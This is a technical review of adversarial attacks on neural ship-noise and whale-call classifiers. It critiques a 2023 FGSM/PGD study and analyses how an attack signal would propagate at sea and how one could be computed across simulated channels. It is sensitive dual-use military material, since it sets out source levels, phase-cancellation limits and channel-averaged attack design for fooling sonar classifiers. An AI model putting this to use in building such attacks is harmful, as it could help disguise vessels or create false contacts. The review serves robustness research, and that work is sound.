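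STM loses most of its accuracy at the smallest step and then settles near 20 per cent, which is too low to be useful and no better than random guessing among five classes. Feng and colleagues interpret this levelling off as resistance to strong attacks and credit the higher-level representations that a standard transformer learns. But STM may have been giving nearly the same answer each time, since labelling every ShipsEar test clip "background noise" would score 22 per cent. This can't fully explain the result, because STM settled at about 15 per cent on DeepShip, where any constant answer would score at least 24. The attack may also have stalled. If the loss is almost flat around a clip, its gradient gives the attacker little guidance even when a successful change exists nearby, a problem known as gradient masking. PGD was slightly less effective against STM at 0.06 than at 0.05, which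 shouldn't happen with a well-tuned attack that is allowed larger changes.

The study didn't compare the attack with random noise of equal strength. On a linear classifier, the attack's √N advantage over such noise would be a factor of 256 here, so the way the perturbation was calculated very likely accounts for most of the damage, but the experiment doesn't measure how much.

### Which ships became which

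Accuracy weights all errors equally, but some would matter much more to a navy than others. On DeepShip, the attacks made all four networks label many tankers as cargo ships. The networks already classified tankers poorly without an attack, so the perturbations mainly worsened an existing confusion between two kinds of merchant ship. On ShipsEar, all four networks mixed up the small-boat class (motorboats, pilot boats and sailing boats) with passenger vessels.

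ResNet made more serious errors, missing ships and detecting one that wasn't there. In the examples that Feng and colleagues show for α = 0.06, both attacks made it classify two ship clips as "background noise", one from the fishing and work boats and one from the ocean liners and roll-on/roll-off ships. Both also made it classify real background noise as an ocean liner. The attacks were designed only to cause wrong answers, not these particular ones.

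FGSM and PGD tended to push a given network towards the same wrong class, but the wrong class differed from one network to another.

The attacks also changed which regions of the spectrogram most influenced the networks' outputs, except for STM on DeepShip. Its heatmaps of these regions hardly changed, especially under FGSM, so inspecting them would not have revealed the attack.

### Convolutional networks against transformers

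Feng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks withstand small perturbations better than transformers, but they scaled the spectrograms to a standard deviation of 1 for the convolutional networks and 0.5 for the transformers. A change of 0.01 is therefore 1 per cent of the spread for the convolutional networks and 2 per cent for the transformers, so an attack with the same α was twice as strong against the transformers.

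The next table corrects for this by comparing the transformers at α with the convolutional networks at 2α. It covers FGSM on ShipsEar and uses the same published accuracies.

| Change as a share of the input's spread | ResNet | DenseNet | STM | UATRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 62.4 | 36.3 | 31.6 | 15.9 |
| 4 per cent | 24.7 | 12.7 | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| 6 per cent | 13.2 | 5.5 | 22.4 | 0 |

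At α = 0.01 DenseNet appeared to lead STM by 36 points, but at equal relative strength the lead is 5 points, and it disappears at 4 per cent. ResNet is still well ahead at 2 per cent, and UATRT is last throughout. Four networks that differ this much are not enough to show which family is more robust.

A change of a given size has more effect when the inputs are on a smaller scale. If the inputs to the toy classifier with the score 3x₁ − 2x₂ shrink by half, it needs weights of 6 and −4 to give the same scores. Changing each input by 0.1 can then move the score by 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1.0, up from 0.5.

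The team's own tests on ShipsEar mostly match the arithmetic. Networks generally kept more accuracy under attack with a standard deviation of 1, and ResNet lost the most accuracy when the team reduced it to 0.5. Feng and colleagues suggest that the smaller spread amplifies high-frequency perturbations, but the arithmetic predicts the same result without that assumption. The arithmetic doesn't explain why STM did better at 0.5 with MFCCs and α above 0.025. The study also describes DenseNet with a standard deviation of 1 as more robust than the other models, but its own table of mel-spectrogram results shows ResNet ahead at every step size.

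The paper recommends normalising to a standard deviation of 1 to make classifiers more robust. This would help only against an attacker who edits the spectrogram after normalisation and keeps to the same α. If the attacker changes the sound instead, normalisation happens afterwards and scales the ship's noise and the perturbation equally.

### Mel-spectrograms against MFCCs

Feng and colleagues repeated the ShipsEar attacks on networks trained with MFCCs. Clean accuracy was slightly lower, at about 92 per cent for three of the networks and nearly 90 per cent for STM. Under attack, the MFCC networks lost less accuracy, particularly when α was below 0.04. By the time α reached 0.06, accuracy had dropped below 20 per cent for the convolutional networks and below 30 per cent for the transformers.

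The authors credit the discrete cosine transform, which they say dampens a perturbation by compressing the frequency information. But if a program keeps all the coefficients, the transform only rewrites each column and discards nothing. The benefit could come from dropping some coefficients, since a classifier that keeps 40 of them in place of 128 mel bands leaves the attacker with fewer than a third as many numbers to change.

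Equal values of α also don't make the attacks equally strong, because the units are different. Changing one mel band by 0.01 alters the level in a narrow range of frequencies, while changing one cepstral coefficient by 0.01 alters the shape of the whole column. A fairer test would make one change to the recording and let each classifier compute its own features from the changed recording. Until someone runs that test, the case for MFCCs as a protection is weak.

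### How small were the changes?

For each attack on ShipsEar, the study reports the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, defined as the power of the original spectrogram divided by the power of the perturbation. The values range from about 15 to 24 decibels. For ResNet under FGSM, the ratio falls from 22.6 decibels at α = 0.01 to 15.0 at α = 0.06.

The drop should be twice that. FGSM moves every number by exactly α (apart from any whose gradient is exactly zero), so the power of the perturbation is α². If P is the average power of the original spectrogram, then

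SNR = 10 log₁₀(P / α²)

Multiplying α by six lowers this ratio by 20 log₁₀ 6 = 15.6 decibels, whatever the value of P. The starting figure is also strange, because a spectrogram with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 has P = 1, which gives 40 decibels at α = 0.01. For UATRT, the ratio rises slightly, from 18.8 to 19.1, when α increases from 0.02 to 0.03, although a larger α should lower it.

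Averaging over only the clips that each attack fooled, a group that grows with α, wouldn't fully explain the ratios. FGSM fooled UATRT on every clip from α = 0.03 onwards, so the group would stay the same and the ratio should fall by 6.0 decibels between 0.03 and 0.06, but it falls by 4.2. Averaging over a different handful of clips for each entry could produce figures like these, but the study doesn't explain how the averages were calculated. The discrepancy doesn't affect the accuracies, but it makes the ratios a poor guide to how strong the perturbations were.

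Feng and colleagues nevertheless describe the perturbations as imperceptible to human hearing. They base this on the ratios and on the spectrograms, which looked alike to them up to α = 0.06. They didn't run a listening test, which would have been difficult because they had no altered sound to play.

Whether a listener would notice a real sound at such levels depends on the kind of sound. Adding a hiss to a similar hiss 15 decibels louder raises the total by only about 0.14 decibels, which is very hard to hear. A steady tone with the same power might stand out clearly. An analyst with a LOFAR display would be even more likely to spot the tone, so a five-second mel-spectrogram is the wrong picture for judging what a sonar operator would miss.

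### Why an edited spectrogram may match no sound

The cells of a real spectrogram depend on one another, so many grids of numbers are not the spectrogram of any sound. FGSM and PGD treat the cells as independent, so they can produce such a grid.

The first reason is that the time windows overlap. With 512 columns in five seconds, the windows start about 10 milliseconds apart, and they usually last longer than that (25 milliseconds is common). Suppose, for simplicity, that each window shares its first half with the previous window and its second half with the next. If the first and third windows are completely silent, the second must be silent too, because every sample in it also belongs to one of its neighbours. Someone editing the grid can still put noise between two silent columns, but no sound could produce that grid.

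Mel bands add a similar restriction. When 128 bands cover the range up to 8,000 Hz, the lowest ones are about 14 Hz apart, but a 25-millisecond window can only separate frequencies that are at least about 40 Hz apart. Several neighbouring low bands therefore measure almost the same energy. No sound could raise one of them much while lowering the next, although an FGSM perturbation may require both changes. This restriction affects the low bands, which hold most of a ship's tones.

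The spectrogram also discards phase, which describes where each frequency is in its cycle. To turn a spectrogram back into sound, a program has to spread the energy of each mel band over individual frequencies and choose a phase for each frequency in each window so that overlapping windows agree. The Griffin–Lim algorithm, a standard method, chooses the phases by repeated correction. It guesses the phases, builds a waveform, and computes the strength and phase of each frequency in each window of that waveform. It then keeps the new phases, restores the desired strengths, builds a new waveform and repeats the process. The resulting sound has a spectrogram close to the desired one, but if the remaining mismatch is as large as the adversarial perturbation, the attack may fail.

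Feng and colleagues could settle the matter with little effort by converting the edited spectrogram to sound, computing a new spectrogram from that sound and giving it to the classifier. They don't report doing this.

Many of the requested changes are also reductions, which are much harder to produce with added sound. If one unit of the normalised spectrogram corresponds to 10 decibels, α = 0.06 changes each cell by 0.6 decibels. To raise a cell by that much, an attacker can add an unrelated sound with about 15 per cent of the ship's power in that cell, or 8 decibels below the ship. An unrelated sound is useless for lowering the cell, because on average its power adds to the ship's. The attacker instead needs a wave in opposite phase that cancels part of the ship's noise. In a file, where the ship's waveform is known exactly, a cancelling wave 23 decibels below the ship is enough. At sea,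 an attacker would have to predict the ship's noise and its timing at the hydrophone to within a fraction of a cycle.

### Changing the waveform instead

An attacker who has the file can avoid impossible spectrograms by changing the waveform and letting the classifier compute the spectrogram as usual. If x now stands for the waveform and M(x) for its log-mel-spectrogram, the attacker looks for the d that solves

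maximise L(f(M(x + d)), y), subject to ‖d‖² ≤ p · ‖x‖²

Here ‖x‖² is the energy of the waveform (the sum of its squared samples), and p is the maximum energy of the perturbation as a fraction of the waveform's energy. With p = 0.01, the perturbation is at least 20 decibels quieter than the recording. Unlike α, p limits something a microphone could measure.

The method is otherwise the same. Windowing, the Fourier transform, the mel filters and the logarithm all have known derivatives, so the chain rule carries the gradient from the spectrogram back to the 80,000 samples of a five-second clip. The program changes the samples slightly, scales the perturbation down if it has too much energy, computes a new spectrogram and repeats. The output is always a sound because the program edits only the samples.

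Attacking the raw waveform was a well-known technique by 2023. Feng and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work that speech researchers had already disrupted a network this way. Wang (2024) applied the technique to radio signals and used an inequality to relate the perturbation's energy to the change in the spectrogram. A weak perturbation can add only a limited amount of energy to the spectrogram, because the Fourier transform preserves energy and each sample falls into only a few windows. With less than 3 per cent of the signal's energy, or about 15 decibels below it, the perturbation cut the detector's mean average precision (a score that penalises both missed and false detections) by 28.1 per cent. Wang found that random noise of equal strength did much less damage.

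The logarithm in a ship classifier loosens that bound in the attacker's favour. If a cell is 30 decibels below the loudest ones, adding a sound of equal power raises it by 3 decibels, and this takes a thousandth of the energy needed for the same rise in a loud cell. An attack on the waveform would therefore probably concentrate on the quiet parts of the spectrogram, between the machinery lines and at high frequencies, but background noise in the sea would cover many of those parts.

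Some newer ship classifiers leave an attacker little choice but to change the waveform. Elsborg and colleagues' network applies learned filters directly to the waveform, so it has no fixed mel-spectrogram to edit. *Parameter-efficient Dual-encoder Architecture with Differentiable Choquet Integral Fusion for Underwater Acoustic Classification* (Mohammadi, Peeples and Van Dine, 2026) describes a classifier that feeds the waveform and the spectrogram to separate encoders and combines the results, giving more weight to whichever representation the water has distorted less. Editing only the spectrogram would leave the waveform encoder with the original sound. A perturbation of the waveform would reach both encoders, but it would have to mislead either both of them or the one with more weight.

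### An earlier attack on whale calls

Feng and colleagues describe their work as the first to bring adversarial attacks to underwater acoustic target recognition. This holds for ships but not for passive underwater listening in general, because two Texas high-school students, Kurtin and Yu, had attacked a whale-call classifier two years earlier. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on neural network whale classifiers* describes their attack on AlexNet, a small convolutional network that decided only whether a two-second recording contained a whale call. The recordings came from buoys that monitor North Atlantic right whales.

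AlexNet classified 92.52 per cent of 6,000 test clips correctly, but a program that always answered "no whale" would score about 80 per cent, because about 80 per cent of the labelled clips contain no whale. Two more useful measures are that AlexNet found 87.4 per cent of the whale calls and that 81.4 per cent of its "whale" answers were right. The students also found and fixed an overlap between their training and test sets, which arose because their training and testing programs had divided the clips independently.

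They tried a wider range of attacks than the ship study later did:

- FGSM was the fastest, but its changes became noticeable once ε exceeded 0.015.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that produces an error. It took about 180 times as long as FGSM.
- DeepFool estimates where the nearest boundary between two classes lies and moves the input just across it. It took about nine times as long as FGSM.
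- Square needs only the network's confidence in its answer. It alters small squares of the picture, with up to 7,500 attempts per clip, and took 1,700 times as long.

DeepFool was the most effective attack, and its changes were unnoticeable to the eye. Most of the attacks made AlexNet classify the majority of clips as "no whale", which would hide any whales in them. With DeepFool, or with FGSM at high strength, the students could force either classification.

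DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner would be useful for ships as well. They find roughly the smallest change that fools the network on each clip, so, unlike accuracy at a fixed α, they would show which vessels are easiest to disguise.

Kurtin and Yu also trained a surrogate model on AlexNet's predictions for about 54,000 unlabelled clips. Strong FGSM perturbations computed on the surrogate fooled AlexNet too, though less often than direct attacks did. DeepFool perturbations computed on the surrogate had no effect on AlexNet, probably because they barely crossed the surrogate's decision boundary and AlexNet's boundary was in a different place.

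Blurring the spectrograms and training on attacked examples both helped defend against the attacks. Together they kept accuracy at 86 per cent under the strongest attack in that test, compared with 92 per cent on clean clips.

The attacked picture is even further removed from the sound here than in the ship study. Each clip starts as a grid of 100 by 55 values, which the program enlarges to 224 by 224 for AlexNet. An attack on the enlarged picture can change 50,176 numbers, but the original grid had only 5,500, so many of the perturbations may not correspond to any grid of the original size, let alone to a sound. The students listed attacks on the raw audio as future work.

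### Work since 2023

No later digital attack on ship-noise classifiers appears to have been made public in English or Chinese. Navies and their contractors may not publish such work, although Feng and colleagues did publish theirs, with Chinese defence funding. In their survey of December 2024, Aubard and colleagues mention one study of adversarial noise on sonar spectrograms, which compares convolutional networks with transformers, as the 2023 paper does. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) still describes representative attack examples for underwater acoustic signals as difficult to generate.

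The closest recent Chinese work concerns audio in general. In *Cross-representation transferable adversarial examples generation for audio classification* (2025), Tian, Long and colleagues, three of them at Harbin Engineering University, developed a way to make perturbations that work across classifiers with different representations of sound. Ship classifiers also differ in how they represent sound, so the method would be an obvious one to try on them.

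Other recent papers use adversarial perturbations to improve training. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bioacoustics* (2025) does this to help classifiers of animal sounds perform better on recordings that differ from their training data. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* cites a similar approach for ships.

Meanwhile, the classifiers have changed. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* reports 95.9 per cent on DeepShip for ResNet18, the same design that Feng and colleagues attacked, and 99.3 per cent for a network adapted from a large speech model. Leakage may account for much of such high scores on DeepShip, and UATRT showed that a high score on clean data does not protect a network from attack. Nobody seems to have published results for the 2023 attacks on these newer networks.

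## What the sea does to an attack signal

At sea, the attack comes from a transducer, the underwater counterpart of a loudspeaker. Water weakens the sound, bends it, repeats it and mixes it with noise before it reaches the hydrophone. The ship's noise goes through the same kinds of change, but usually to a different degree, because the ship is somewhere else. At each frequency f, the hydrophone receives

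Y(f) = H₁(f) · S(f) + H₂(f) · A(f) + N(f)

S is the ship's noise, A is the attack and N is the ambient noise. At each frequency, the channels H₁ and H₂ are complex numbers that scale a signal's strength and shift its phase.

### How loud the attack must be

Far from the surface and the seabed, sound spreads over a growing sphere. Its intensity falls with the square of the distance r, so the transmission loss is 20 log₁₀ r decibels, with r in metres. Where the surface and seabed confine the sound, it spreads more like a growing cylinder, and the loss is only 10 log₁₀ r. Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Cylindrical vs. Spherical Spreading* derives this from the area of the cylinder's wall, which grows in proportion to r.

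Suppose a ship 5 kilometres from the hydrophone has a source level of 160 dB. (Underwater levels are relative to 1 micropascal.) Spherical spreading reduces the level by 74 dB, so the ship's sound arrives at 86 dB. An attack signal 20 dB weaker would arrive at 66 dB. To produce that level from 500 metres away, where the loss is 54 dB, the attacker needs a source level of 120 dB. From beside the ship, the attacker needs 140 dB, which is a hundred times the power.

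How much the attacker gains by moving closer depends on the spreading law. *Geometrical attenuation*, a university textbook chapter, says that spherical spreading usually applies only within 1 to 5 kilometres of a source, so the 5-kilometre ship is at the limit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Sonar Propagation* uses a mixed rule for a source in the middle of water 2,000 metres deep. Spreading is spherical at first and cylindrical at longer range, so the loss is 60 dB at 1 kilometre and 70 dB at 10 kilometres.

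| Spreading | Ship at the hydrophone (dB) | Attack at the hydrophone (dB) | Source level needed at 500 m (dB) | Source level needed beside the ship (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 86 | 66 | 120 | 140 |
| Spherical to 1 km, then cylindrical | 93 | 73 | 127 | 140 |
| Cylindrical | 123 | 103 | 130 | 140 |

None of these sources is powerful. A source that radiates equally in all directions emits about 8 microwatts of sound at 120 dB and about 0.8 milliwatts at 140 dB. By comparison, the hypothetical submarine-search sonar in Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Sonar Equation Example* has a source level of 220 dB.

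Seawater also turns some of the sound into heat. Morozs, Gorma and colleagues (2020), in *Channel Modeling for Underwater Acoustic Network Simulation*, give the usual formula for this absorption, due to Thorp, in decibels per kilometre with f in kilohertz:

a = 0.11 f² / (1 + f²) + 44 f² / (4100 + f²) + 0.0003 f² + 0.0033

Over 5 kilometres, absorption is about 0.3 dB at 1 kHz, 4 dB at 8 kHz and 14 dB at 16 kHz. Over 500 metres, it is a tenth of that. A nearby interferer's signal therefore reaches the hydrophone with its high frequencies almost intact, while those of a distant ship have weakened. The attacker can fill the high-frequency part of the spectrogram with little power, but has to reduce the high frequencies if the attack is to resemble a distant ship.

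### Competing with the background

Ambient noise sets a minimum level for the attack. The passive sonar equation, as Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *SONAR Equation* gives it, is

SNR = SL − TL − (NL − AG)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, SL the source level, TL the transmission loss and NL the noise level. AG is the array gain, the amount by which a hydrophone array reduces noise from directions other than the one it is steered towards. (An active sonar's signal suffers the transmission loss twice, once on the way out and once on the way back.)

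Wind and waves produce most of the noise between 100 Hz and 100 kHz. Morozs and colleagues give its level in each 1 Hz band as

N_wind = 50 + 7.5 √w + 20 log₁₀ f − 40 log₁₀(f + 0.4)

where w is the wind speed in metres a second and f is again in kilohertz. In a 10-metre-a-second wind, this comes to 68 dB at 1 kHz. A spectrogram cell 7.8 Hz wide, the width in Mohammadi and colleagues' spectrograms, collects about 77 dB.

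If the ship's 86 dB and the attack's 66 dB are both levels within such a cell, measured by a single hydrophone with no array gain, the ship is 9 dB above the noise and the attack is 11 dB below it. The wind therefore disturbs the cell more than the attack does. If the wind drops to 1 metre a second, the noise in the cell falls to about 61 dB and the attack is 5 dB above it. An attack that works on a calm day may need over ten times the power to work on a windy one.

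At lower frequencies, calm weather helps less because distant shipping causes much of the noise. *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* puts shipping noise at 10 to 1,000 Hz near commercial routes, with levels that can exceed 100 dB. That frequency range includes the machinery lines that many ship classifiers rely on.

### What a transducer can emit

A ship's lowest tones are hard to imitate with a small device. A source much smaller than the wavelength makes sound by swelling and shrinking, and the pressure at 1 metre is

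p = ρ (2πf)² V / 4π

In this formula, ρ is the density of seawater, f is in hertz, and V is how far the source's volume swings either way. A 140 dB tone at 1 kHz requires a swing of about 4 cubic millimetres. At a blade rate of 8 Hz, the same level requires nearly 70 cubic centimetres, over 15,000 times as much.

An attack therefore needs a frequency limit as well as a power limit. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* restricts its attack signals to a fixed band so that a real speaker could emit them. Cavitation limits the power of very strong sources, but according to Coppens, Dahl and Sanders (1979) in *An Introduction to the Sonar Equations with Applications*, at frequencies below 10 kHz it begins when the sound pressure roughly equals the surrounding water pressure. Near the surface that is about 220 dB, far above any level in the budget.

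The band limit matters less against a classifier that uses DEMON spectra. A small transducer could emit hiss at several kilohertz and vary its loudness eight times a second, which would produce a false blade rate without any sound at 8 Hz. Echoes would blur this rhythm if they spread over much of its 125-millisecond period.

### Bending and shadow zones

The speed of sound in the sea is about 1,500 metres a second, and it rises with temperature, salinity and pressure. Near 10°C, warming the water by one degree has about the same effect as going 200 metres deeper. Sound bends towards water in which it travels more slowly. By Snell's law, cos θ / c stays constant along a ray, where θ is the ray's angle from the horizontal and c is the local speed of sound.

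When the water cools with depth, rays bend downwards and leave a shadow zone that no direct ray reaches. If the speed falls steadily by g metres a second for each metre of depth, the last direct ray just grazes the surface, and it travels horizontally between the surface and depth z over a distance of

r = √(2cz / g)

A value of g = 0.1 corresponds to cooling by about one degree every 30 metres. For a propeller 5 metres down and a hydrophone at 100 metres, the two parts of the ray then cover 390 and 1,730 metres, so the shadow begins about 2.1 kilometres from the ship. The ship in the level budget, at 5 kilometres, would be well inside the shadow, while an interferer at 500 metres would have a clear path. These conditions would suit an attacker creating a false contact, but little of the ship's sound would reach the hydrophone for an attacker to disguise.

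Other temperature profiles favour the ship. In a North Atlantic example by Morozs and colleagues, sound travels more slowly in a layer around 100 metres down, which traps it and carries it a long way. An interferer outside such a layer could lose much of the advantage of being closer.

Sound can still reach shadow zones, however. Coppens and colleagues reproduce measurements at 530 Hz in which considerable sound reached a receiver where ray theory predicted a shadow. Scattering from the surface was too weak to explain it, but a normal-mode calculation, which treats the sound as waves filling the whole channel, predicted it.

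### Reflections

Sound reflects from the sea surface with almost no loss but with its pressure reversed. If the surface is smooth and there are no other reflections, the pressure at the hydrophone for a source of unit strength is

p = e^(ikR₁) / R₁ − e^(ikR₂) / R₂

R₁ is the length of the direct path, R₂ is the length of the reflected path, and k is 2πf/c. *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (Domingos, Santos and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting pattern, known as Lloyd's mirror. Because reflection reverses the sign of the wave, the two arrivals cancel when the reflected path is longer by a whole number of wavelengths. They reinforce each other when it is longer by an odd number of half-wavelengths.

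With a source 50 metres deep, a hydrophone 100 metres deep and a horizontal distance of 1 kilometre, the direct path is 1,001.2 metres long and the path reflected off the surface is 1,011.2 metres long. Because of this 10-metre difference, the two arrivals cancel at frequencies about 150 Hz apart. The sound is about 40 dB weaker at a cancellation than it would be from the direct path alone, and nearly 6 dB stronger midway between cancellations. An attacker's tone at 1,056 Hz would almost disappear.

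Lowering the source by 1 metre increases the path difference by 20 centimetres, which shifts the relative phase of the two arrivals by nearly 50 degrees at 1 kHz. The cancellation at 1,056 Hz moves to 1,036 Hz, between two and three spectrogram cells lower. An attacker who wants to place sound in particular cells therefore has to know the source's depth to well under a metre.

Source depth also affects the received level. If the ship's propeller is 5 metres down and 5 kilometres away, the direct and surface-reflected paths differ by only 20 centimetres. At 100 Hz the two arrivals nearly cancel, so the ship is about 21 dB weaker than spherical spreading predicts. An interferer 50 metres down and 500 metres away is about 4 dB stronger than predicted. At that frequency, the interferer therefore has a 25 dB advantage over the ship, in addition to the difference in spherical spreading.

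The pattern is this sharp only when the sea is smooth and the frequency is low, usually below about 1 kHz according to Coppens and colleagues. Waves scatter the reflected sound, which makes the cancellations less complete. Wide frequency bands also blur the pattern. With 128 mel bands up to 8 kHz, the highest bands are about 330 Hz wide and average over two cancellations. Bands near 1 kHz are about 65 Hz wide and can fall largely inside a single cancellation.

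Real channels have more than two paths. Morozs and colleagues simulated a source 200 metres down and a receiver 5 kilometres away at a depth of 250 metres. With a flat surface, four paths connected them, and the most direct arrived 8 milliseconds before the rest. Waves from a 10-metre-a-second wind added a second surface reflection, and an uneven seabed added many more arrivals. (They chose this as a relatively extreme case.) Each arrival has a strength Bₙ, a delay τₙ and a phase shift θₙ, and the channel is their sum:

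H(f) = Σₙ Bₙ(f) · e^(i(θₙ − 2πfτₙ))

In shallow water, the arrivals can spread over more than 100 milliseconds, according to *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*. Spectrogram columns are often only 10 to 32 milliseconds apart, so a sharp change the attacker intended for one column may smear over several.

Ship classifiers train on recordings that already contain such reflections. Domingos and colleagues filtered out part of the pattern and raised the Matthews correlation coefficient, a score that accounts for classes of unequal size, by 2.3 percentage points on DeepShip and 2.6 on VTUAD. Natural reflections therefore seem to do the classifier only modest harm. An attack is more vulnerable to them if it depends on exact levels in many cells. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* did not test its attack signals against reflections, because its simulation leaves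 out the surface and the seabed.

### Movement

When a source approaches at v metres a second, each frequency rises by

Δf = f · v / c

A ship or interferer moving at 5 metres a second, about 10 knots, produces a Doppler shift of 3.3 Hz at 1 kHz and 0.3 Hz at 100 Hz. Both are smaller than a 7.8 Hz spectrogram cell, so Doppler shift barely changes a ship's spectrogram. It is a serious problem for underwater communications engineers partly because they use higher frequencies. At 24 kHz, a speed of 0.6 metres a second shifts a signal by 10 Hz.

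Phase is much more sensitive to motion. In a 128-millisecond window, a source moving at 5 metres a second covers 64 centimetres, or 0.43 of a wavelength at 1 kHz. This shifts the phase at the hydrophone by about 150 degrees relative to a stationary source.

A ship's movement also shows on a LOFAR display. As the ship passes, its tones drop in frequency and its cancellations trace hyperbolas. Coppens and colleagues show how an analyst can combine the two to work out the ship's speed, depth and closest distance. Sound from an interferer at another depth or distance traces different curves.

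### Why loud cells are hard to empty

Let X be the ship's contribution to one spectrogram cell and D the attack's, both after their journeys. The spectrogram records the power of the sum:

|X + D|² = |X|² + |D|² + 2 |X| |D| cos φ

The last term depends on φ, the phase difference between the two sounds. If the attack has a tenth of the ship's amplitude, the second term adds 1 per cent to the power, but the last can add or remove up to 20 per cent. An attacker who fully controls φ can raise the cell's power by 0.8 dB or lower it by 0.9 dB. If φ is random, the last term averages to zero and the mean power rises by only 0.04 dB.

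| Attack relative to ship in the cell | Change if the phases agree | Change if they are opposite | Change in mean power if the phase is random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB weaker | +0.8 dB | −0.9 dB | +0.04 dB |
| 10 dB weaker | +2.4 dB | −3.3 dB | +0.4 dB |
| Equal | +6.0 dB | Complete cancellation | +3.0 dB |
| 10 dB stronger | +12.4 dB | +6.7 dB | +10.4 dB |

An attack 20 dB below the ship changes individual cells by about 0.6 dB even when its phase is random, but the attacker can't choose which cells rise and which fall. In cells where the ship is loud, the attack therefore acts much like random noise, which is a poor attack on a linear classifier. In a quiet cell, where the attack is 10 dB stronger than the ship, the level rises by at least 6.7 dB whatever the phase.

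To quiet a loud cell, an attack must cancel the sound already in it, as active noise cancellation does. Even if the two sounds are equal in strength, their phases must be within 18 degrees of exact opposition to lower the cell by 10 dB. At 1 kHz, 18 degrees corresponds to 50 microseconds, or less than 8 centimetres of path. If the phase error exceeds 60 degrees, the attack makes the cell louder.

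Nobody can predict the waveform of a ship's cavitation hiss. An interferer between the ship and the hydrophone could record the hiss as it passed and emit an inverted copy, but the copy would need the same accuracy at the hydrophone for every path that carries much of the sound. An outside source can therefore add sound to quiet cells, but it can hardly remove sound from loud ones.

Steady low tones are a partial exception. At 8 Hz the wavelength is 188 metres, so an error of 9 metres shifts the phase by less than 18 degrees, and the attacker can predict the tone from its recent behaviour. To stay in phase for five seconds, the attacker must estimate the frequency to within about 0.01 Hz. The attack must also match the tone's full strength at the hydrophone. Under spherical spreading, matching a 160 dB tone from 5 kilometres away requires a 140 dB interferer at 500 metres. At 8 Hz, that level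 requires the large transducer whose volume swings by 70 cubic centimetres.

### Computing one attack for many channels

An attacker who doesn't know the channel exactly can look for a sound that works in many plausible ones. This method, called expectation over transformation, is familiar from attacks on cameras, where the angle and lighting vary. In the sea, the attacker looks for the sound a that solves

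maximise (1/K) Σₖ L(f(M(h₁ₖ ∗ sₖ + h₂ₖ ∗ a + nₖ)), y), subject to limits on the source's power and frequency band

In this formula f is the classifier again, M computes the spectrogram, and K is the number of simulated cases. The computation goes like this:

1. Draw a set of cases, each with its own positions, depths, temperature profile, sea surface, noise and ship recording.
2. Pass the ship's noise and the current attack signal through their channels, add the noise and compute the spectrogram.
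3. Calculate the loss for each case and trace its gradient back through the spectrogram and the channel to the emitted signal.
4. Average the gradients, change the signal slightly, and bring it back within the limits on power and frequency.
5. Repeat with newly drawn cases.

Averaging over simulated channels removes the parts of an attack that depend on phase. Suppose the attack is 10 dB weaker than the ship in a cell at 1 kHz. In one channel it arrives in opposite phase and lowers the cell by 3.3 dB. In another, the source is half a wavelength (75 centimetres) closer, so the same signal raises the cell by 2.4 dB. Over many channels the gains and losses largely cancel, so the program tends to drop that part of the signal. It keeps sound that fills a quiet cell, because that helps in nearly every case.

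An attack signal designed to work across many channels will probably occupy frequency bands wider than the spacing between cancellations, because a narrow tone would vanish in some of the channels. It will probably also need to be louder than a signal designed for one known channel. If the attacker also varies the ship recordings when computing the signal, the result is a universal perturbation.

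The attacker has to choose how widely the simulated conditions vary. Too narrow a range may produce a signal that depends on the details of a few particular channels, while too wide a range may leave no quiet signal that works in all of them. A fair test uses channels that weren't used to compute the signal, preferably from another simulator or from measurements at sea, just as a fair test of a classifier uses ships it hasn't trained on.

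### What propagation simulators supply

Three kinds of simulator are in common use, and Discovery of Sound in the Sea's *Propagation Modeling* explains where each one works.

| Method and common program | Works best when | What it calculates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray tracing (BELLHOP) | The wavelength is much shorter than the water depth | Strength and travel time of each arrival | Misses some low-frequency effects |
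| Normal modes (KRAKEN) | The water is shallow for the wavelength and the range exceeds a few depths | The sound field at one frequency, as a sum of modes | Slow at high frequencies, awkward if conditions change along the path |
| Parabolic equation (RAM-GEO) | Conditions change along the path and sound travels nearly horizontally | The sound field at one frequency along the path | Slow at high frequencies, inaccurate close to the source |

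As a rule of thumb, frequency has little effect on the accuracy of a ray model such as BELLHOP once the water is more than ten wavelengths deep. That threshold is about 150 Hz in 100 metres of water, and 750 Hz or higher in the 20 metres or less where the Vigo team recorded ShipsEar. Many machinery lines are below 750 Hz, so BELLHOP is the wrong tool for modelling them in shallow water. An attacker can instead use a normal-mode program to calculate the field at many frequencies and combine the results into an impulse response.

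Coppens and colleagues note that each mode has a cutoff frequency below which it cannot carry sound along the channel. In water 20 metres deep over a flat seabed in which sound travels at 1,600 metres a second, the standard formula gives a lowest cutoff of about 54 Hz. Shaft and blade tones below this fade quickly with distance, whether they come from the ship or from an interferer. The hiss lies at higher frequencies, so its rhythm can still carry the blade rate.

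A single run of BELLHOP models the channel at one instant. VirTEX repeats the calculation as the source, the receiver and the waves move, so it includes Doppler shift. Waymark does something similar for a chosen path of the source and receiver, and can use normal modes as well as rays. Either would give the attacker more realistic training channels, but Morozs and colleagues consider them too slow for simulating whole networks, and a computation that needs thousands of channels would have a similar problem.

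Simulators need the water depth, the seabed material, the temperature profile and the roughness of the surface. Public maps of the seabed have data points around 1 kilometre apart, which is too coarse to predict individual reflections, so Morozs and colleagues added random hills up to 20 metres high. The simulated channels are realistic in general but don't match any actual place. They are good enough for averaging over many channels, but not for cancelling a ship's noise, which requires accuracy to within a few centimetres.

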